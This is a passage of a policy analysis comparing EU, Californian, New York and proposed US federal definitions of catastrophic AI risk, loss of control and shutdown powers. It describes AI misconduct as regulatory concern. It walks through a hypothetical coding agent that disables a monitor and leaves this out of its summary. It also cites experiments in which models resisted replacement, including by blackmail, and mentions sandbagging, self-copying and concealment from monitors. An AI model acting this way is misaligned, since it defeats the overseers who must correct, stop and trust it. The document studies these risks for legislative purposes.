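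The last item in the recital's list is a chain reaction whose damage could spread through "an entire city", a whole field of activity or a whole community. This is the closest the recital comes to a harm threshold, but unlike a Californian threshold, it indicates how far the damage might spread without requiring it to spread that far. The harm it describes is also much smaller than the human extinction that a Californian committee mentioned in its analysis of SB 1047.

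*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on how courts might assign responsibility for AI disasters, calls the Act's recitals "nonbinding but clarifying". Recitals create no duties, so nobody can be fined for breaching recital 110 itself, but a court can use it to decide what an article means. If a company claimed that self-replication was too speculative to be a risk to public security, the AI Office could answer that legislators had named it in the recital.

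Article 55 requires companies to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, the official version of the Code's safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, cites both that article and recital 110 as the legal basis for identifying risks. The recital's scenarios therefore affect companies mainly through the Code, a voluntary document that interprets a binding article.

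Signing the Code gives a company some legal protection. Hacker and colleagues describe this as a "presumption of conformity", while Samwald and colleagues warn that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory can therefore expect the AI Office to judge it by the Code's terms, but a company that follows those terms could still lose a dispute.

### Four risks that every signatory must assess

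*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes two ways that companies following the safety chapter identify risks. They work out for themselves which risks their model poses, and they must also assess four "specified systemic risks" regardless of what they conclude about their model.

The full English text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The first specified risk is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, from accidents as well as attacks. It would cover a model that led a legitimate laboratory to release a pathogen by mistake, whereas SB 53's weapons provision requires help with a weapon. Cyber offence covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" and includes giving human attackers a significant advantage. It would cover the attack on the electricity company in which a gang entered each command, if the company were European. SB 53 does not cover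 that attack. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers, and has no equivalent in the three American laws.

In the Code, loss of control covers the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Losing any one of these abilities is enough, so the definition would cover a model that engineers can switch off at any time but can't train to stop lying about its work. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, uses a narrower definition, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes beside the Code's. It requires systems to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

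| Scenario | Code of Practice | SB 53 definition |
|---|---|---|
| A novice tries to make a nerve agent with a model's expert help | Signatory must assess it | Counts if the harm could exceed the threshold |
| A gang directs a large cyberattack step by step with a model's help | Signatory must assess it | Does not count |
| A model escapes its developer's control without hurting anyone | Signatory must assess it | Counts only if a foreseeable escape could cause harm above the threshold |
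| A campaign uses a model to deceive millions of voters | Signatory must assess it | Does not count |
| A widely used model discriminates against job applicants | Signatory must consider it | Does not count |

For the other track, signatories start from the five kinds of effect in Article 3(65) and list possible risks. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, sexual abuse images, the concentration of power, and threats to economic security, privacy and non-human welfare. Signatories then assess whether each risk meets the Act's criteria, and consider whether it could spread quickly, set off other risks or be hard to reverse. A company can conclude that discrimination by its model is a serious problem but not a systemic risk, which it can't do for loss of control.

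Hacker and colleagues call the absence of fundamental rights from the four specified risks a significant gap. They doubt that companies or the AI Office will give much attention to risks outside the four. The gap is only in the Code, since the Act's definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights. When enforcement began, Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) listed threats to fundamental rights alongside loss of human control among the risks that providers had to address. But companies use the Code to write their assessments, and it gives them far more detail about compulsory risks such as weapons and loss of control than about fundamental rights.

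### Why propensities imply misalignment

An appendix to the Code lists possible sources of systemic risk under three main headings. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as finding software flaws or planning over long periods. Propensities are what it tends to do when it has a choice. Affordances are what its surroundings allow, such as access to tools, computing power or a factory's controls.

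Someone worried only about misuse could look largely at a model's capabilities and affordances, because a criminal who already intends harm would use the model for knowledge or labour. Propensities matter most when the model itself might make the harmful choice.

Suppose two models are equally good at programming and hacking. When an engineer ends a task early, one model stops, while the other disables the process meant to stop it, though no user asked it to. The two would score the same on a test of ability, but a test of propensities would show that only the second resists control. Because the Code lists propensities, that difference is relevant to whether a company should release the model.

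Some of the ten listed propensities are ordinary defects, such as unreliability and a tendency to make things up. Others describe a model that works against people. They include misalignment with human intent, "lawlessness", collusion with other AI systems, resistance to having its goals changed, and "power-seeking". The technical rules address the same concern. Signatories must reduce the chance that a model deceives its testers by, for example, deliberately performing badly. The Code's definition of "insider threats", a phrase that normally refers to disloyal employees, includes AI models that copy themselves to systems outside the company.

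The duty to examine propensities is weaker than this language suggests. Tests must cover a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" lets providers choose among them. Providers must define risk levels by capabilities but only "may" add propensities. A provider could therefore set its limits for loss of control almost entirely by what the model can do, though it would still have to describe the model's propensities in its report to the AI Office.

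Existing research doesn't settle what to measure either, so two conscientious companies could follow the same appendix and test for quite different things. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) found no explicit link in the Code between the four risks and the listed capabilities and propensities, so its research team had to work out its own. For loss of control, they chose abilities including self-replication and AI research. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the evidence on capabilities and propensities as scattered, and notes that scores on many tests are reported without being related to loss of control.

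### One model through the assessment cycle

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses the example of a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software by itself, inside a frontier laboratory. Suppose a company that has signed the Code builds such an agent. Its engineers already use the agent to improve the company's training systems, and European customers are due to get it in June. The details and figures that follow are invented, but the steps come from the Code.

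Loss of control is on the compulsory list, so the company must include it when identifying risks and write scenarios for it. In one, an engineer tells the agent to speed up a training run. The agent finds that a monitoring program is slowing the run, switches it off and leaves this out of its summary. Over the next month it makes hundreds of similar changes, until nobody knows which ones to reverse.

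**Analysis.** The company reviews published research and past incidents, then tests the agent in a copy of its own systems. The Code treats 20 business days as suitable for most tests and normally also requires independent outside evaluators. In 200 trials, the agent disables the monitor six times, a rate of 3%. It never manages to copy itself to an outside server. The company must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimates need not be numerical. It rates the scenario "unlikely" and "severe".

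To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the company uses three levels it defined earlier. At the first, a model can work alone for an hour. At the second, it can work alone for a day and change the systems it runs on. At the third, it can copy itself elsewhere and keep running without help. The Code requires the company to define at least one level that the model hasn't reached, and the third meets this requirement because the agent has reached only the second. Under the company's own rules, a second-level model is acceptable only if it doesn't interfere with monitoring, and the agent doesn't meet this condition.

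**Mitigation.** The company can't go ahead until it has reduced the risk. It removes the agent's permission to change monitoring software, adds a second monitor and retrains the agent to report obstacles. The Code acknowledges that training on examples of bad behaviour may make future cases harder to detect. After making these changes, the company has to repeat the identification, analysis and acceptance steps.

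This time the agent interferes with monitoring in none of 400 trials. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 400 independent trials would be (1 − *p*)^400, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.75%. The company therefore can't rule out a rate just below that at the usual 95% confidence level. With 10,000 tasks a day, there could be about 75 attempts daily. The Code requires a "safety margin" to account for such uncertainty, but the company chooses its size.

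The company decides that the risk is now acceptable and sends the AI Office a report explaining why. The report must include the conditions under which that conclusion would no longer hold. The Code doesn't require the office to approve the report before the sale, although the Commission has separate powers to restrict or recall a model. The company must reassess the risk before giving customers a new tool that materially changes what the agent can do. It must also normally update the report at least every six months while the agent remains among its most capable models on sale.

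Under the Code's recommended arrangement, the executive who monitors this process must not also run research or product development. In the example, this separation would stop the head of research from checking an assessment that could delay their own product. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) found that companies most needed clarification on how to divide these responsibilities.

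The cycle has a weak point before June, when the engineers are already using the agent. The Code applies to a company's own use of a model, so a finding of unacceptable risk should restrict the engineers too. But the company must do the full assessment only before sale and after certain later changes. Until then, shorter tests may be enough unless the results show that more testing is needed. The scenario the company fears could therefore occur when the agent has had only the shorter tests.

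### Who has signed the safety chapter

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Meta said in 2025 that it would not sign because "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*.

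The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows companies that have no model with systemic risk to sign the safety chapter and choose which models it will cover, so a signature doesn't show that a company has such a model. The chapter's chairs assumed when writing it that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

Non-signatories must still comply with Article 55, but they can dispute what it requires. Because the Code's compulsory list of systemic risks binds only signatories, Meta, for instance, could accept that weapons are a systemic risk but dispute that manipulation is. It would have to defend that position to the AI Office using Article 3(65) and recital 110.

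### Open and closed definitions

The EU combines a broad legal definition with a detailed list in non-binding official guidance. California's definition covers only risks that meet a fixed threshold and arise through one of a few listed routes.

The Act's open definition can cover dangers that nobody anticipated. If models began to cause disasters in some new way, European officials could apply Article 3(65) at once, and experts could revise the Code without changing the Act, whereas California's legislature would have to amend SB 53. The open definition also suits loss of control better. A model's escape is a warning even if nobody dies, and a company can test for it without predicting whether a later escape would kill more than 50 people.

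The first argument for a closed definition is that companies can see which harms count. The definition also applies to every developer the law covers, whether or not they have signed a code. Elected legislators chose the routes to harm in SB 53, while appointed experts drafted the Code's list. Hacker and colleagues cite a constitutional objection to the European arrangement, that such vague terms give whoever applies them a great deal of political discretion.

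Vagueness may also help the companies, since a company facing a fine has an incentive to argue for the interpretation that suits it. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy* summarises a paper by the researcher Theodoros Karathanasis, who asks whether providers will exploit unclear terms such as "significant impact". The legal scholar Christoph Winter says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the Act's most important provisions on frontier AI have more than one reasonable interpretation.

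The American definition leaves room for interpretation, because "material" and "meaningful human oversight" are imprecise terms. Both systems also let companies set their own limits for acceptable risk. On balance, the European texts give loss of control more weight, because signatories to the Code of Practice must assess it as a named risk, with no minimum number of deaths. This difference is much smaller for a company that hasn't signed.

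Hacker and colleagues propose defining systemic risk broadly and stating separately which companies have duties, using explicit thresholds such as training computation or company size. This would provide some of the certainty of a closed definition, because a developer could check whether the law applied to it without anyone having to decide how many deaths count as a catastrophe.

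## How the federal bills of 2026 define the danger

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026, but several proposals were circulating. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July with four colleagues. The same six had released a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes the July bill as the core of that draft without its sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research.

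The sponsors mostly borrowed California's closed definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft largely matched the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, and the July bill repeats SB 53's figures of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. Kyrylenko (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* that the bill Anthropic circulated in Congress also uses these figures. Kyrylenko attributes the threshold to Anthropic, but California had enacted it a year earlier.

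| Text | Danger that counts | Government powers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Largely as in SB 53 | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Discussion draft; its core became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses, through unpublished help with weapons (including cyber weapons), unsupervised cyberattacks and four listed crimes, or evasion of control | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | Sent to House committees on 23 July; not enacted |
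| Senate negotiators' draft, September | No published definition; one negotiator named biological and nuclear threats | Block a model's release, subject to challenge in court | Talks stalled in late September; no published text |
| Anthropic's bill, October | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Block a model after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Circulated privately, then leaked; Anthropic promised revisions |

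### Cyber weapons and unpublished help

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps most of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, including the requirement that the harm come from a single incident and the exclusion for public information. It mainly changes the part on weapons, adding cyber weapons and replacing California's "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available".

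This covers much of the human-directed hacking that SB 53 omits. The gang's step-by-step attack on the electricity company would probably fall within the FRONTIER Act, because the model found a flaw that nobody had published. But the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", so the developer could argue that a list of typed commands isn't one. That argument would be much weaker if the model had written a program to wipe the company's records.

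Dropping "expert-level" also widens the range of likely attackers beyond novices. The federal wording covers a trained chemist who needs only one small, unpublished tip, provided the tip contributes materially to the harm. But if a model coached a novice through textbook methods, the company could argue that this help, though expert-level, was publicly available. A lawyer could argue that anything a chatbot on public sale provides is publicly available. The sponsors probably meant available from some other source, since the bill's exclusion for public information refers to sources "other than a foundation model".

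The FRONTIER Act treats evasion of control as SB 53 does, so a model's escape alone does not meet its definition of the danger. Its reporting rule is wider, because a developer would have to report any loss of control within 72 hours, whereas SB 53 requires a report only if somebody was hurt. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, sought to add language on containing models after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Depending on its wording, a containment duty could make escape count as a danger even when no casualties are forecast.

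### The same words in a heavier law

In SB 53, the definition mainly determines what a company must discuss in its published plan. A company that isn't sure whether a risk is "material" can include it by adding a few pages. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same definition would also determine when the Secretary of Commerce could stop work on a model. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years, so companies would have good reason to dispute the definition's wording.

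Suppose a model still in development copies itself to outside servers, and the staff can't find all the copies, but nobody is hurt. The developer has to report the escape, but the Secretary can't suspend work on the model without finding a risk that meets the whole definition, including the harm threshold. The developer would reply that the copies have done nothing so far. The definition is adequate for planning, but it demands a lot of evidence from an official who has to act on a warning.

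The bill's procedure partly makes up for this. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without advance notice if the danger leaves no time for it. That order lasts at most 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence, but can't normally go to court until there is a final order. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it. A court can overturn it only on limited grounds, such as that the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious".

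The word "imminent" protects companies less than one might expect. The Secretary can act only against an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". But a catastrophic risk is already a possibility of future harm. If a model could help someone make a nerve agent three years from now, the risk is present today even though the deaths are not. Read literally, the definition could let the Secretary act against almost any catastrophic risk that a company describes in its own plan. A judge would probably require "imminent" to mean more than that. Until one did, companies might write less candid plans, because what they disclosed could later support an order against them.

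The bill would also require the largest developers to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The level is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. SB 53 has no such test, so likelihood matters much less under it.

The result depends heavily on how the verifier values a life, which the bill does not specify. Suppose a verifier puts a model's benefits at $40 billion and each life at $10 million. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, or $10 billion, so the model would pass. A verifier might reasonably refuse to treat a million deaths as a sum of money, but the bill doesn't forbid that calculation. The Secretary's emergency power does not involve weighing benefits against harms, so the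 Secretary could still issue an order against a model that passed.

Two further provisions imply a more alarming scenario than the casualty threshold does. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order against one model also applies to later models trained substantially on its outputs. This makes sense if dangerous knowledge or behaviour can pass from a model to its successors. Orders can also cover models that the company uses only internally, which implies that a model can be dangerous before it is sold.

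The emergency power would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. To act on a danger outside the definition, such as mass manipulation of voters, officials would need authority from another law.

### Release as the moment of danger

The Senate negotiators appear to have had a narrower scenario in mind. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said he was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Majority Leader John Thune on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", as Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. His description covers weapons and leaves out loss of control. However, he gave it in a social media post, which is weak evidence of how a bill defines the danger, and Klobuchar spoke more generally of "the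 risks posed by AI systems".

The reported powers fit the weapons scenario. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could block the release of certain unsafe models and that companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Blocking a chatbot's release would keep it from helping a terrorist, unless someone stole the model. It would do much less to prevent damage caused by a model that its developer is still testing.

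The Senate draft would impose a heavier duty than SB 53. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that companies would have to show they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. This is closer to SB 1047's duty of reasonable care than to a duty to publish a plan. The definition would therefore matter after a disaster as well as before it, because a court may have to decide whether the company should have guarded against that kind of harm. A definition limited to biological and nuclear weapons would make that question easier to answer, but it would not require companies to take precautions against a model escaping and attacking hospitals.

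In a September letter to Thune and Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups complained that companies had not been fully open about "loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The groups asked for mandatory independent evaluation of models before deployment and of AI development itself. By the end of the month, the Senate talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session after the November election.

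An earlier Senate bill also tied its requirements to a model's release. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Department of Energy testing program that developers above a set level of computing power would have to join before putting their models on the market. Testers could look for a model's tendency to resist control as well as its knowledge of weapons, so this approach need not be limited to misuse. But a test required only before sale may come too late if the company is already using the model internally. Solender's (2026) *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* reports that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026.

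Anthropic's bill sets the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act but uses a different procedure. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and judges review the decision later. Anthropic's procedure suits the weapons scenario better than loss of control. If a company is three weeks from releasing a model with dangerous knowledge of pathogens, the government has time to go to court. An escaped model could keep spreading while lawyers prepared their case, although judges can grant emergency orders quickly.

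Other members of Congress made more drastic assumptions. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a power to order dangerous models shut down, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Gold reported that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A ban implies that no test or precaution would make such a system safe enough.

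### Which definition would survive

California, New York and Illinois share one definition. A federal law could displace it by preempting, or overriding, state law. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower but has no end date. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risks.

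Those areas cover most of what the state laws do. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. If the FRONTIER Act passed, the state definition would remain in law with few duties attached, and the federal definition would take over. The bill bars states from enforcing laws in these areas as well as adopting them, which suggests that existing duties would end too, even if states argued that those duties aren't "new".

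California's definition would probably survive in SB 53's whistleblower section, because the federal override covers disclosures and reports by developers, not by their employees. State attorneys general could still sue under the federal law, but they would have to use its definition.

The federal definition would also limit how far the bill overrides state law. For disclosure and audits, the bill would displace state rules only where they concern catastrophic risks. A state could probably still make a company publish its precautions against deceiving voters, because that danger falls outside the definition. If Congress widened the definition to include manipulation, states would lose that power. The override is broader for incident reporting, where it covers safety and security incidents of any size.

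The sponsors' main argument for a national standard is that companies shouldn't face a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The states' definitions don't yet differ much, although the duties they impose on companies differ more. The argument would become stronger if other states adopted their own definitions, or if New York and Illinois changed theirs, because a company could then have to assess the same model against several lists of dangers.

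Opponents accept federal rules but want states to be free to go further. The coalition behind the ARI letter asked for a federal "floor", with binding standards set by the government instead of by companies. SB 53 falls well short of that because each company writes its own plan and chooses its own limits. Its terms are easier to justify in a state law meant partly to gather evidence than in a permanent national rule. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) makes a similar judgment about the June draft, calling it the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance because of its sweeping override of state laws.

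The FRONTIER Act addresses some of these objections. A federal official would set minimum requirements for companies' plans, and licensed verifiers would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, citing its narrower override of state law and its auditing rules. But developers would still choose their own risk thresholds. The official could raise the size limits that decide which companies the law covers, but couldn't expand the definition of catastrophe to include a new route to harm. Only Congress could do that, and states would have lost much of their power to act before Congress did.

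The effect of overriding state AI laws therefore depends on which text Congress passes. The FRONTIER Act would replace the state definition with one that covers more cyber misuse and keeps loss of control. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan. If its final definition covered only biological and nuclear threats, the main American definition of AI catastrophe could omit loss of control.

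## Shutdown duties and government powers to stop a model

An off switch works against only some dangers, so a legal duty to have one is good evidence of the scenario its drafters had in mind. SB 1047's definition of critical harm did not mention a model escaping control, but the bill would have required developers to build a way to shut their models down. SB 53 and the state laws modeled on it have no such duty. The idea returned in July 2026 in a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

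### Full shutdown in SB 1047

SB 1047 defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of the model and all its "derivatives", as long as the developer controlled them. Derivatives included exact copies, copies with some further training, and copies built into other software. This breadth mattered because a company with millions of customers runs many copies of a model at once, so stopping one would achieve little.

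SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model "promptly" before they began training it. The bill didn't define "promptly", so an hour or a day could arguably have qualified. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the bill didn't prescribe a method. A company could have used a software command, a way to cut the power, or both.

SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down but mostly let them decide when to do so. A developer had to describe the conditions for a shutdown in its safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and follow the protocol. If a company had promised to shut down any model that disabled its own monitoring, then let such a model run for another week to meet a customer's deadline, California's attorney general could have sued for an injunction. The attorney general could have sought a fine only if the violation caused harm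 or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the fine was capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million.

A developer carrying out a shutdown also had to consider, "as appropriate", whether it would disrupt critical infrastructure. If an electricity company used the model to balance supply and demand, a sudden stop could cause the kind of harm the bill was meant to prevent. The bill gave no rule for weighing that risk against the danger of leaving the model running, so a developer reluctant to shut it down could have used the clause to justify waiting. A careful developer would have arranged a backup in advance.

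Companies that rented out large computing clusters also had to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The duty applied to clusters that could theoretically perform at least 10^20 operations per second, which is fast enough to complete 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. This gave someone other than the developer a way to stop a model if the developer's own controls failed.

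### When an off switch helps

A shutdown is most useful when a model is misbehaving and still on its developer's servers. For example, engineers might discover during training that a model has been altering the records they use to grade it. Stopping the run would prevent further changes while they find out what else it has changed. A shutdown would also help if an update caused a company's hosted agents to start deleting customers' files.

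A shutdown capability can also help against misuse. If a trick for getting nerve agent recipes out of a chatbot spread online, the developer could take the chatbot offline until the problem was fixed. But suspending accounts or adding a filter would often be enough, and a company doesn't need either before training starts. Requiring a shutdown capability that early makes more sense if the drafters feared what a model might do in the laboratory. Theft is also possible before release, but the developer can't shut down a thief's copy.

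Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can run the model elsewhere. SB 1047 dealt with theft mainly through a separate duty to protect models against intruders, including highly skilled and well-funded ones. The shutdown switch at the computing cluster would have added little, because operators needed one only for customers using enough computing power to train a covered model, and running a stolen model takes far less.

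Weights that a developer deliberately publishes are just as hard to recover. The *Summary* confirms that the bill did not require developers to shut down open-weight copies outside their control. If a company published a model and later found that the model could design pathogens, it could shut down the copies on its own servers but not the ones other people had downloaded.

A shutdown also cannot remove information the model has already given out. Someone who wants to poison a crowd can print the model's explanation of a synthesis route and keep working after the model is shut down. The shutdown does deny that person further help, and it prevents the model from helping the next person who asks.

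The shutdown duty seems designed for something close to a model that resists shutdown or has copied itself, but how it applies to such a model is less clear. A copy on an outside server is arguably no longer under the developer's control, so the company could complete a "full shutdown" in the legal sense while the copy kept running. The bill was stricter about resistance. If a model could block the shutdown command, its developer arguably lacked the required capability and would have been violating the bill. But the developer had to build that capability before training, when there was no model to test it on.

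By 2025 there was evidence of such resistance, but only from experiments. In its July 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a model that, when it was due to be replaced, inserted its own code into the computer meant for its successor. In another test, researchers told a version of Claude that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model resorted to blackmail. The committee noted that experts disagreed considerably about how large the danger was. These experiments are a reason to put the shutdown switch where the model can't reach it and to use it early, before copies of the model exist elsewhere.

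### What replaced the duty in California and New York

When SB 53 reached the committee in July 2025, it required companies to describe how they would respond to a critical safety incident but did not mention shutdown. The committee amended the bill to also require companies to disclose whether they could "promptly shut down copies of foundation models owned and controlled" by them. A company could lawfully answer no, but customers and officials would have known that it lacked this ability, and few companies would have wanted to admit that. The committee limited the disclosure to models under the developer's control because nobody can fully shut down a model whose weights have been published.

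The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), dropped the shutdown disclosure. It requires large developers to describe how they approach "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", but does not mention shutdown. The committee's September analysis lists simpler disclosure requirements among the changes that answered opponents' concerns, but does not mention this one, so it is unclear whether anyone objected to the shutdown disclosure itself or whether it was removed as part of a general simplification.

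SB 53 keeps some of the purpose of SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Large developers must describe how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight, which is hard to do convincingly without explaining how they would stop the model. They don't have to promise to maintain a shutdown capability, but any that do are legally bound by the promise, because developers must comply with their published plans.

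New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul first signed it in December 2025, instead barred the largest companies from releasing a model when the release "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*, which quotes this provision, notes that the meaning of "unreasonable risk" was left to later regulation or litigation. The state's attorney general could have sought an injunction as well as fines.

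SB 1047 contained a similar ban on release alongside its shutdown duty. The two address different dangers. A ban on release keeps a model with dangerous knowledge of pathogens away from the public. Only the ban helps with open weights, because the developer loses control of them once they are published. It helps less with a model that starts to misbehave during training.

The March 2026 amendments replaced the article containing New York's prohibition with duties modeled on SB 53. Neither New York's frontier AI law nor California's now forbids releasing a model whose risk is too high.

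### The EU's power to restrict or recall a model

The EU AI Act doesn't explicitly require developers of general-purpose models to build an off switch, though signatories of the Code of Practice must assess the risk of losing the ability to shut a model down. Article 93 lets the European Commission require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Broadly, withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new customers, and recall takes it back from existing customers or disables it.

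The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU. Oddly, the article sets no comparable condition for the more drastic measures, which need only be necessary and appropriate. In practice the Commission would probably try milder measures first, since EU law requires official action to be proportionate.

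The Commission could act against a model without any minimum number of people being in danger. It could act if a model repeatedly deceived its testers, or if it was good at manipulating voters, which the American definitions of catastrophe don't cover. By contrast, the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act requires a risk that meets the bill's harm threshold.

The procedure suits a product with a persistent fault better than a model that is spreading. The Commission may start with a "structured dialogue" and make the provider's promises binding. Under Article 94, providers normally get at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, although officials can move faster in urgent cases. Withdrawal and recall are remedies for products on the market, so they do little about a model that its developer is still testing, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have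 downloaded.

### The Lieu–Moran bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require companies to be able to shut down their AI models and let the government order them to do so. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The Department of Homeland Security would write rules within 90 days requiring companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down.

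SB 1047's duty began before training, whereas the federal bill's rules would cover companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company could argue that a new model was exempt because it had earned nothing the year before, though the department would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year.

The department could order a company to act once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

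- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario"

The bill defines loss of control as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include a model that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission. The term normally means that nobody can reliably correct or stop the system, but the bill does not require this. A coding agent that deleted failing tests to report success might qualify, even if an engineer could fix the problem in a minute. The main safeguard is that the department's order must be proportionate to the incident.

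*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the shutdown power as one for systems that can cause "catastrophic harm". The bill covers much more than catastrophes, since three of its four kinds of incident require no deaths or damage. This lets officials respond to a warning sign without having to predict a disaster.

But under this bill, the department can intervene only after the incident has happened. It could not intervene if a company were about to release a model that could teach novices to make a pathogen. It could act after an attack that killed ten people, if the model's help counted as unintended conduct that caused the deaths. The bill is so much better suited to loss of control than to weapons, and the opposite is true of New York's original prohibition.

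| Text | A deployed agent hides its actions from a monitor, but nobody is hurt | A company is about to release a model that gives novices expert help with a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developer must be able to shut it down, and must do so if its protocol requires it | Release prohibited if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53 as enacted | Developer follows its own published plan | Developer follows its own published plan |
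| RAISE Act, first version | Deployment prohibited if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Release prohibited if the risk is unreasonable |
| RAISE Act, amended version | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | Commission can require mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Commission can require mitigation or restrict release |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Department can order a slowdown or shutdown | No order until an incident occurs |

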